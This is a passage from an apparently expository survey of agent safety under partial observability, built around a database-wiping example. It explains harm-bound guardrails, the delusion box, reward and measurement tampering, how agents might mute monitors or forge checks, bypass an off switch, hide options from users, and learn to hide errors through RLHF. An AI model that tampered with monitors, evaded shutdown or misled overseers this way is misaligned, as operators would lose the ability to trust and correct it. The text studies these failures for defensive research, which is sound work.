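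For a 95% guarantee whichever theory is true, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the designer chooses 0.004. The table shows what happens if the agent first tests the check on known production systems and then gets one "quiet" reading from the target.

| Tests on known production systems | Posterior: sound, weak, dead | Average probability of harm | Highest in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769, 0.101, 0.130 | 0.042 | 0.1 |
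| 5, of which 1 "quiet" | 0.976, 0.024, 0 | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| 15, of which 3 "quiet" | 0.999, 0.001, 0 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

An agent that averages over the theories may wipe without any tests if the limit is 0.05. The guardrail permits the wipe only in the last row, after the weak theory has dropped out of the set. Ten tests with two "quiet" readings would not be enough to remove the weak theory, because its posterior would still be 0.0046.

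The required α depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. For the guarantee to cover a theory with a prior of one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005. Excluding the weak theory then takes about 45 tests with typical results instead of 15. A broad prior covers more possible worlds but gives each one less probability, so the guardrail has to keep more theories in the set for longer.

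Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten possible actions. Each action has or lacks each of ten features, and its average reward is the number of features it has that are also on a hidden list. The hidden list is equally likely to be any of 1,024 possible lists. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game, so the agent's incentive to earn reward conflicts with safety.

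With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging the risk over all theories.

These results favour averaging more than the theory suggests. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. The theorem gave no protection at the intermediate values of α that left the agent useful. However, the game is tiny, and in other problems an unlikely theory may predict far more harm than the average indicates.

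The paper lists several obstacles to practical use. Computing the posterior and searching for the most cautious plausible theory are hard, and a full theory of the world may be too large to work with. A designer has to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability. If a neural network estimates the bound, the agent that proposes actions might learn to find the network's mistakes.

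The record of harm can be faulty too. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when the log records harm make the same predictions while the log works, so past data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail is likely to keep both theories until the log first fails. It can therefore reject an action that would corrupt the log, provided such corruption is harmful under the theory of actual harm.

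### Pessimism with a mentor

A cautious agent that never tries anything new may never find out that an action is safe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this by giving the agent a mentor, either a person or an existing policy known to be safe. The agent plans for the worst of its plausible world-models, and a single parameter determines how many models it considers. When its pessimistic estimate of its own performance falls below its estimate of the mentor's, it lets the mentor act and learns from the result.

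"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, even if the designer did not think to forbid it. The agent can defer to a mentor. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. In the database example, the agent could leave early decisions to an experienced administrator and learn which databases are safe to wipe.

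This guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event, so it no longer applies to a kind of accident that the mentor has already caused. It also requires the mentor to act safely on the available information, which is a separate problem when a person and an agent see different things. The agent itself is an idealised Bayesian learner that no computer can run in full.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

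All these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true process is among the hypotheses. When the agent models faults as part of the hidden state, the actual fault must be one of those it considers and must have a positive prior. Robust planning requires the true model to be in the set of models considered, and the harm bound requires the true theory to have a positive prior.

Suppose the designer in the small case above leaves out the weak theory, and the check really is weak. Once a "live" test has ruled out a dead check, only the sound theory remains, and the guardrail reports a risk of 0.027 instead of 0.077, which is the same error as in the previous section. No choice of α can fix this, because the calculation never includes the weak theory.

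Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, tries to weaken this assumption. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for every observation, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe just part of the environment and leave the rest unspecified. It therefore corresponds to a convex set of probability distributions. The agent evaluates a policy by its expected result under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy.

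For instance, a hypothesis might be only that a production system looks quiet at most 60% of the time, whatever the cause. The agent then needs no model of office hours, firewalls or traffic counters. Under this hypothesis, checking once and wiping after "quiet" has an expected harm of at most 0.06. The agent can hold many such hypotheses and learn which fit, whereas a robust POMDP usually starts from a single set.

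The results so far are mainly theoretical. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves limits on how much reward an agent loses while learning to make certain repeated choices when an adversary picks each outcome's distribution from a set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends these limits to a wider class of problems, including some reinforcement learning, but doesn't address how to compute the decisions efficiently.

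*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), by the economist John Harsanyi, objects to worst-case rules with the example of a New Yorker who has a tedious job and is offered a much better one in Chicago. Someone who judges each choice by its worst possible outcome has to refuse the offer, because the plane might crash. An infra-Bayesian agent need not refuse, since it averages over outcomes within each distribution, and a hypothesis can state that crashes are rare. But if a hypothesis leaves the probability of a crash open, the agent also refuses.

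The approach therefore assumes a weaker form of realizability, in which the truth must fit at least one of the partial descriptions rather than match a complete model. If production systems look quiet 90% of the time, the 60% hypothesis is false and its limit on harm does not hold. Bengio and colleagues also hope that bounds based on partial explanations could remove the need for one theory that is correct about everything, but they leave this to future work.

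### The objection that the agent will do too little

An agent can follow any of these rules and still refuse nearly every useful action. If a designer adds more faults to the hidden state, the agent may treat a long run of reassuring readings only as evidence that the sensor is broken. In robust planning, a single far-fetched model can determine the policy.

The harm bound has a deeper version of this problem, because some alarming theories fit everything the agent has seen. Suppose one theory predicts that wiping copies is harmless until the thousandth wipe, which will destroy customers' data. It matches the true theory's predictions for the first 999 wipes, so those wipes don't change the ratio between the two theories' posteriors. If the alarming theory starts with enough weight, the guardrail blocks the thousandth wipe however much evidence it has. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that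 such theories can survive any amount of data and suggest a mentor as one possible way to limit the damage.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. Dave and colleagues cite water reservoirs and power systems as areas where engineers use worst-case control. If an agent that cleans up databases refused most requests, operators would probably raise the limit or switch off the guardrail, which would leave customers with less protection than a moderately cautious agent would provide.

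Excessive caution can also cause harm. In the exploding game, the episode ends if the guardrail rejects every action, so stopping is always safe. Stopping is not always safe for an insulin controller, because withholding a dose can injure the patient. If the guardrail counts that injury as harm, every dose, including none, may be harmful under some plausible theory. In that case, the designer needs a rule for choosing the least harmful action.

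## When the agent's actions change what it observes

The checks in the previous section failed on their own. An agent can also cause such a failure, for instance by blocking a sensor or editing a log. It has a reason to do so if its reward, or its compliance with a limit, depends on what the sensor shows.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and a program d to the box. The environment produces an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). Initially, d leaves every observation unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but can find out by experimenting. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence.

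A reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of the observation. The argument that it will use the box runs as follows:

1. If the box exists, the agent can program it to show a reward of 1 at every step. If it doesn't exist, trying to use it earns at least 0. The expected reward per step from using the box is therefore at least P.
2. An agent that leaves the box alone earns some average r̄ if the box exists, and at most 1 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is at most P r̄ + (1 − P).
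3. The agent maximises expected reward, so it uses the box as soon as P > P r̄ + (1 − P), if not earlier. This simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the threshold is 0.67, and if it earns 0.9, the threshold is 0.91. Exploration can bring P close to 1, so the agent eventually crosses either threshold. It will probably try the box much sooner than these thresholds suggest, because they rest on the assumptions least favourable to the box. Suppose instead that honest work earns 0.9 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt to use the box reduces that by only 0.01. The agent then tries the box once P exceeds 0.09.

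A prediction-seeking agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. If it programs the box that controls its observations to show the same thing forever, it will never be wrong again. Learning the real environment takes longer than learning that the box exists. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so an agent makes roughly log₂(1/ρ) errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability ρ. If environments with a box have a combined prior of 1/8 and the true one has a prior of 1/1,000, the agent makes about three errors before it is convinced that there is a box and about ten before it learns the true environment. It therefore stops learning about the environment early and uses the box.

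A knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, tries to make observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the environment behind the box from observations it wrote itself, so Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal agent of this kind will not use the box consistently. This doesn't make the agent safe, because it could wipe a database to learn who depends on it, and nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

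Ring and Orseau present these as arguments, not full proofs. They also point out that the reward-seeking agent has to forge only the reward and can leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it can still see and plan. They then consider an environment that can alter the agent's program. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because it can keep its reward at 1 for as long as its program stays intact.

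### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argues that designers can avoid the problem by defining utility on a model of the environment instead of on observations. His agent first infers the most probable model q from its history h. It then computes

u(h) = Σ_z Pr(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible sequence of hidden states in the model. This is an average over hidden states weighted by the agent's belief, like the expected cost in a constrained POMDP.

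In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three variables, each true or false. Their values follow a fixed cycle, except that one variable has a 1% chance of flipping at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and earns 1 if it correctly guesses the third, which always takes the value that one of the observed variables had a step earlier. The agent can also replace both observations with any values it likes. If it doesn't replace them, its guess is always right. After one step of forged observations, its next guess is right 99% of the time, and after 100 such steps, 66% of the time. Forging observations cannot make a guess correct, so the agent doesn't do it.

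Hibbard shows this for two examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He notes that an agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs observations, so it loses nothing by forging them. The designer also has to describe what matters, such as "John Smith is healthy", before knowing what the agent's learned model will look like, and the description may not match anything in that model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the approach requires an accurate model, but argues that inaccurate models already cause simpler failures, such as a person shooting themselves because they mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

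### Limits on readings and limits on states

A designer faces the same choice when defining a cost. Suppose a harm monitor raises an alarm whenever customers lose data, and the agent in the database example can mute this monitor by giving up 2 in reward. The operator sets a recursive limit of 0.05. The table shows which plans this limit allows when cost counts alarms and when it counts destroyed production databases.

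| Plan | Reward | Expected alarms | Expected harm | Allowed if cost counts alarms | Allowed if cost counts destroyed databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe at once | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No | No |
| Check, wipe only after "quiet" | 6.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Mute the monitor, then wipe | 8 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Check, wipe after "quiet", mute and wipe after "live" | 8.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Yes | No |

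If cost counts alarms, the last plan is the best one the constraint allows. Under this plan, the agent mutes the monitor only when it has evidence that a wipe would do harm. The expected harm is 0.1, the same as with no constraint, but an operator who reads the monitor sees a system well within its limit. The constraint is also the agent's only reason to tamper. Without it, the agent would wipe at once for a reward of 10 and leave the monitor on.

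If cost counts destroyed production databases, a wipe in production has a cost of 1 whether or not the monitor is on. Muting the monitor doesn't change the database, and a muted monitor is silent in both production and a copy, so the agent's probability of being in production stays at 0.1. An unchecked wipe still exceeds the cost limit. Muting would reduce the agent's reward by 2 without making that wipe permissible, so the agent checks instead and earns 6.4.

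Forging the check doesn't help this agent either, because the observation model O(s′, a, o) depends on the last action. If the agent forces the check to return "quiet", a correct model gives that reading probability 1 in both states, and the belief again stays at 0.1. But if the model treats the forced reading as genuine, the probability of production falls to 0.027 and the limit permits the wipe. The same error can occur if the agent remembers only a short window of its history and has forgotten that it forced the check, or if another agent uses the check without knowing that it was forced.

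Defining cost on the hidden state still leaves an agent one reason to tamper with checks. If a recursive limit of 0.15 leads the agent to decline an optional check, it would also give up some reward to block an automatic one. A rule that stops an agent from skipping available checks must therefore also stop it from disabling them.

### When the model's hidden state is only the reading

Hibbard's reply works only if the variable that the designer calls "harm" represents actual harm. An agent that learns its model from experience builds its hidden state to predict observations. If the monitor has always worked, its alarm has sounded exactly when data was lost, so the agent's observations cannot distinguish the two, as with the harm log in the previous section. The designer's description of harm could therefore fit a variable for either one. If the cost function is attached to the alarm variable,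 it formally limits a hidden state but in practice limits a reading, and the agent again gains by muting the monitor.

To tell a reading from the fact it reports, the agent needs runs in which the two differ. In Hibbard's example, it can produce such runs by forging its observations for a few steps and then stopping. It finds that the cycle has usually continued during the forging, which a model containing only the visible readings cannot explain. A designer could do something similar by muting the monitor on a test system, deleting some data and inspecting the disk.

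*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of interference more generally. It adds a variable Θₜ to the POMDP to represent how observations depend on the state, so that Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ). An agent tampers with the input to its reward function if it moves Θₜ outside the range that the designer intended. For example, a robot that tapes a picture over its camera is tampering, but one that turns its head is not. In the paper's grid world, the agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area, but it can also stick fake diamonds to its lens. It gets the highest reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

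An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has a reason not to tamper with the camera, because it needs the camera to see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent and the reward function use separate sensors. In the database example, the harm monitor is separate from the check, so the agent can mute the monitor without losing any information it uses to choose its actions.

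One remedy is to base reward on the full history, including the agent's actions. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the designer can reward only behaviour that follows it. In the grid world, this means rewarding one step up, one step right and then stopping. But a designer who already knows the right policy could just program it. A more practical version for constraints is to add a penalty for muting the monitor, though this covers only the ways of muting it that the designer has thought of.

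They also examine Hibbard's proposal, in the form of a reward function that takes the agent's belief as its input. It depends on several conditions:

- **Observations must sometimes reveal the facts that matter.** A model trained to predict observations has no reason to represent lost data if nothing the agent might later see depends on it. Customers' complaints could provide that reason in the database example.
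- **The reward function must interpret the belief correctly.** One version of a model may store 90% confidence in production as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version may store it as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent might also seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets.
- **The agent must have no incentive to interfere with its own model.** An agent that foresees how retraining will change its later choices may try to prevent the retraining. An agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use lacks this incentive, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the environment only through the agent's actions.

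The last condition matters for any designer who expects to correct the agent's observation model after deployment.

### Experiments in which agents could move their feedback

Most simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel that its actions cannot affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that protection by storing the feedback in objects in a three-dimensional simulated world. For instance, the distance between two blocks along one axis represents the current reward, and the agent can change it by picking up the blocks and moving them. The simulator also records the true reward, which the agent never sees, so researchers can measure how much the stored value differs from it.

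In one task, small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. Three kinds of agent behaved very differently:

- An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent went straight to the blocks and carried them away, ignoring the apples.
- An agent that imitated a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, although it did somewhat worse than the demonstrator. The blocks stored the demonstrator's recommended actions.
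- An agent that followed an adviser's estimate of the value of each action mostly collected apples. When an apple brought it next to a block, it picked the block up, because this immediately raised the estimate that it read.

The last agent considered only the immediate effect on its feedback, so a short planning horizon reduced tampering without preventing it. These results, from a simple task in 2020, show that the choice of feedback affects tampering. They don't test Hibbard's proposal, because none of the three agents computed its reward from a belief about the hidden state. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback intact.

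### Detecting tampered measurements

A designer who cannot rule out tampering can still try to detect it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing detectors. Each example consists of a text, several measurements and a claim that the measurements are meant to check. In a small trusted set, the measurements always show correctly whether the claim is true. In a larger untrusted set, all the measurements may be positive even though the claim is false.

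In the simplest dataset, the text is Python code in which a robber may take a diamond from a vault. The measurements are the greatest shine and hardness in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. Code that removes the diamond can still pass all three if it leaves an equally hard rock behind and overwrites the functions that report shine and print the description. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the detector has to use that model to tell real successes from fake ones without access to the true answers for the untrusted set.

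Accurate predictions don't solve this problem. A model can correctly predict that the description will mention a diamond because it has detected that the code overwrites the printing function. The model may contain this information, but its output is the same as it would be for a vault with a real diamond. The blog post *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering* treats this as a case of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but that its training doesn't reward it for reporting.

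One of the detectors learns from examples where the measurements disagree, which suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and then looks for similar internal signs in examples where all the measurements are positive. On the diamond dataset, this detector and three others beat simpler methods, though the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close the four came to a detector trained on the true answers. On stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, learning from disagreement worked best but was far from perfect. On computer programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, the specialised detectors did worse than the simple ones. The detector that learns from disagreement would also have little to learn from if the agent successfully muted every monitor on its first attempt.

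Another approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for outputs that a model produces in an unusual way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that this requires better methods for dividing a network into separate mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead compares each new output with trusted examples, using influence functions to estimate how much both depend on the same learned parameters. A model may also use an unusual mechanism in a harmless situation that the trusted examples don't cover, so an anomaly doesn't prove tampering.

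*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) works on the data instead of the model's internals, using a causal graph of the variables to distinguish a measurement error from a real change in the process. In the database example, a broken traffic counter would affect only the traffic figure, whereas a real loss of traffic would also reduce customers' orders. An agent that can also forge the orders can defeat this test.

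*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) introduces a benchmark that directly measures tampering by language-model agents that build machine-learning systems. An agent can raise its reported score by changing the code that computes or reports it. It can also use held-out test data during training. The benchmark runs each attempt in a fresh workspace and measures both behaviors.

### When an agent can be said to observe an event

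All of these methods assume that some of the agent's observations are genuine. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, gives a formal condition for this. He describes the possible worlds as combinations of independent factors. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value, and two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W everything the agent cares about. The agent observes E if

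- A is orthogonal to whether E happens, and
- among the worlds in which E does not happen, A is orthogonal to W.

Suppose the agent's choice cannot affect whether an event happens, and if the event doesn't happen, the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely choose as if the event has happened.

A simple version of the database example has two factors: the reading of the check, and what the agent chooses to do if the reading is "quiet". If the reading is "live", the agent always stops. W is whether the database survives.

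| Reading | Agent's choice for "quiet": wipe | Agent's choice for "quiet": stop |
|---|---|---|
| "Quiet" | Wiped | Intact |
| "Live" | Intact | Intact |

The reading doesn't depend on the agent's choice. In the "live" row, the database survives whatever the agent chooses. Both conditions hold, so the agent observes the "quiet" reading.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent faces two transparent boxes. The small one contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the large one only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing the large box full, would take that box alone. The contents of the large box therefore depend, through the prediction, on what the agent chooses when it sees the box full. That choice and the event that the box is full share a factor, so by Garrabrant's definition the agent does not observe that the box is full, even when it sees the money. The agent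 cannot safely treat the contents as settled and take both boxes for an apparent extra $1,000, because an agent that would do so would normally find the large box empty.

The other condition fails in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays the agent only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent's choice has no effect on the coin, but the choice still matters in the worlds where the coin lands heads.

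An agent that can tamper with its check is in a similar position to the agent in front of the boxes. Suppose the database agent has a third option, to force the check to return "quiet" and then wipe the database. The reading now depends on the agent's choice as well as on the traffic, so the agent no longer observes "quiet". Replacing the reading with the traffic itself doesn't help, because although the agent's choice can't change past traffic, it still determines whether the database survives when the traffic shows a live system.

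Under this strict definition, an agent that could force the reading does not observe it, even if the agent never forces it. Garrabrant presents this part of his work as speculative and suggests that real agents may have to treat such independence as an approximation. In the database example, the designer can restore both conditions by running the check on a machine the agent cannot alter.

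## Deferring to a person who sees something different

Under a common safety rule, an agent lets a human decide when it is in doubt. In the database example, the agent could ask the operator before it wipes anything. Suppose she accepts a risk of up to 0.15 of wiping a production database and knows only that 10% of databases are production. If the agent asks before every wipe and doesn't share its reading, she approves every time, so asking prevents no harm. If it wipes on its own after a "quiet" reading and asks only after a "live" one, the risk when it asks is 0.31. She should then refuse, but if she thinks the agent asks before every wipe, she still puts the risk at 0.1 and approves.

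Sending the reading with the request solves the problem here. The problem is harder when the human and the agent each know something the other doesn't and cannot easily share all of it.

### The off-switch game with private information

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an agent can act, switch itself off or let a human decide. The agent and the human receive the same payoff, which depends on preferences that only the human knows. If the action might be either good or bad, the agent does best by deferring to a rational human.

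The human in that game knows everything the agent knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. Their game has one round:

1. Chance draws a hidden state. The human and the agent each receive their own observation, which may reveal only part of it.
2. The agent acts at once, waits for the human's decision, or switches itself off.
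3. If the agent waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.
4. Both receive the payoff u_a(S) if the action goes ahead in state S, and u_o(S) if it doesn't.

Waiting carries no penalty, and both players know the rules and the probabilities. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

In the paper's main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on just one of the two versions, and only the agent knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a reward of 0.

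| Human's version | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0, approving has an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. The human keeps the same policy, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. All of the gain comes from legacy code on version 1.0. This code is harmless, but she would have stopped it for fear that it was modern. So an agent that shares her goals has a reason to bypass her off switch, even though she is rational.

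This incentive disappears if the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows, even if neither knows the full state. An optimal agent can then always defer. If the agent knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer.

### More information can mean less deference

Giving either player better information never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach, because Blackwell's argument for a single decision-maker also holds for two players who share a payoff. Extra messages can't lower it either, because the players can ignore them. But the policies that best use the new information may involve less deference.

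In a variant of the file game, the human's version is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| Human's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit, she refuses on both 1.0 and 1.1, because approving would lose 0.75 on average. The agent then does best by always waiting, for a payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, she approves on 1.1 as well, which is right for type B but wrong for type A. Over the three versions, waiting with type A now earns a total of −2 + 3 = 1, while running it without waiting earns 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. So the agent stops waiting with type A, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

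Giving the agent less information can also make it defer less. In another example, an agent that can't tell "some" bugs in a program from "many" asks its human less often than one that can.

Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues prove this with an example, but with their payoffs, an agent with two possible messages could also reach the top payoff by always deferring. The version below changes three payoffs to break this tie, and its twelve combinations are equally likely.

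| Human sees | Agent sees X | Agent sees Y | Agent sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −2 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

- **No messages:** The human can safely approve only in the last row. The agent always waits, and the payoff is 30/12 = 2.5.
- **Two messages:** The agent uses them to tell her whether it sees X or Y, so she can also approve the two cases worth 5. No message is left for Z. If Z shares a message with Y, she approves in rows 2 and 4, and Z contributes −2 + 10 = 8. If the agent acts alone in Z, it contributes 9. The agent therefore stops deferring in Z, and the payoff is 39/12 = 3.25.
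- **Three messages:** The agent can report exactly what it sees, so it always waits again. The payoff is 43/12 ≈ 3.58.

Without messages, the agent loses nothing by deferring in Z, because she approves only the row in which the action is always good. With the two messages, she approves more often, and some of those approvals would be wrong for Z. One can construct examples where deference is as rare as desired by making Z more common and scaling the payoffs to match.

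### What a request tells the human

In the file game, a human who knows the agent's policy can learn from both its requests and its silence. If it asks, she can infer that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also study a human who draws no such inferences. Information still has the same odd effects on deference, but telling this human more can now also lower the shared payoff. In one example, the payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she learns to distinguish two cases she had treated alike.

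Asking can also be pointless when the human ignores what the request implies. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to grasp an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket will give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grasp is worth −840 on average if it is hazardous and 430 if it is safe, and she puts the probability of a hazard at 0.3. Her expected payoff is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve. Asking would lower the payoff by 100, and the robot expects her to approve, so it doesn't ask and will probably topple the stack.

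If she understands that the robot asks only about hazardous grasps, she stops it. The robot assigns a probability of only 0.5 that she is the kind of operator who would want to stop it, but the arrangement still gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. If she doesn't understand when the robot asks, she may have to learn from accidents. In Tong's example, 90% of hazardous grasps topple the stack or drop the item, and safe ones never do.

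The robot in this model can only act or ask. If it could also stop by itself, it could prevent the accident without needing the operator to believe it. Stopping would be better unless the other kind of operator gained more than 840 from the hazardous grasp.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

An agent can also influence the human's decision by changing what she sees, just as it can alter its own observations. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study this in games where a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows, and each sees part of the environment. They call an action observation-interfering if another action has the same effect on the environment and the same immediate reward but gives the human a strictly more informative observation. One observation is more informative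 than another if someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first, without knowing the state.

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. They find three reasons for an optimal assistant to interfere.

The assistant may have private information that it can't state directly. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. She doesn't know which ones are compatible with her system, but the assistant does. If it can't send her a message, it does best by hiding the incompatible versions, so that anything she picks will work. The incentive to hide versions disappears if the assistant has no private information or can communicate everything it has observed without any penalty. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

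Whether the shortened list contains less information depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it hides exactly the incompatible versions, the short list shows her which versions are compatible, and the full list wouldn't. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids it. The human may need to know the assistant's policy to benefit.

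An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In one example, the human chooses between two computers that both use ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it had graphics processors, so that her choice reveals a preference the assistant can use later. The assistant gains from this only if she simply picks whichever computer looks better. A human who plays optimally could signal her preference through her choice, and if both players can send messages freely, she can state it.

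The remaining reason is human error. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, whereas a summary says only which option is better. The human chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is its expected value and β measures how reliably she chooses. With β = 1, the results are:

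- **Summary:** She compares 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average.
- **Manual:** She compares 1 with 0 half the time, and then chooses wrongly 27% of the time. Her average is 3.86.

The summary helps because this model assumes that people are careless when little is at stake, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on people. In their simulation of a choice between five products, an assistant with no private information gained nothing by hiding products from a fairly reliable human. The more private information it had, the more it gained by hiding products. With a human who chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which meant making the choice itself.

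### Training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a model's behaviour, and training favours the kind they prefer. The standard method assumes that they see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case where they see only partial observations, such as a log, and judge each example by its expected value given what they believe happened.

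Let J(π) be the true expected value of policy π, and J_obs(π) its expected value as it appears to the human. Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which she overestimates the outcomes, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

With enough comparisons, and if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such a policy can go wrong compared with the truly best one:

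- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ is higher and the policy looks better.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻ is lower and the policy is actually worse, because it gives up value to make a good impression.

They prove that at least one of these must occur if the policy that looks best is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look best. Compared with the truly best policy, the policy that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J, so by the formula its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

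In their first example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because somebody must later work out what went wrong. When the log is empty, the human assigns probability 0.1 to a hidden failure and 0.9 to the agent never having tried, which is worth 0.

| Policy | True value | Value as it appears |
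|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hide errors | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 4.7 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, and would stop doing so only if the human suspected a hidden failure behind at least 83% of silent logs. But in another example, where a successful installation leaves a silent log by default, a human who suspects that the agent skipped the work teaches it to print long logs that she would rather not read.

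Lang and colleagues then gave the learning algorithm the human's actual beliefs. In small simulations with an artificial human, the algorithm found the best policy in three of four cases where the standard method had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the error-hiding example, a successful installation looks the same to the human whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show how the human values the difference. The correction also requires knowing what real people believe when they read a log, which varies from person to person.

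Emmons and colleagues cite later experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, both from 2024, in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. They contrast this with an optimal assistant in a similar software task. An installation works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, her best choice is not to run the experiment, which earns 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and earns 0.5 on average. The assistant turns logging on because its payoff depends on the actual result rather than on her approval.

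### Whether to make deference a fixed constraint

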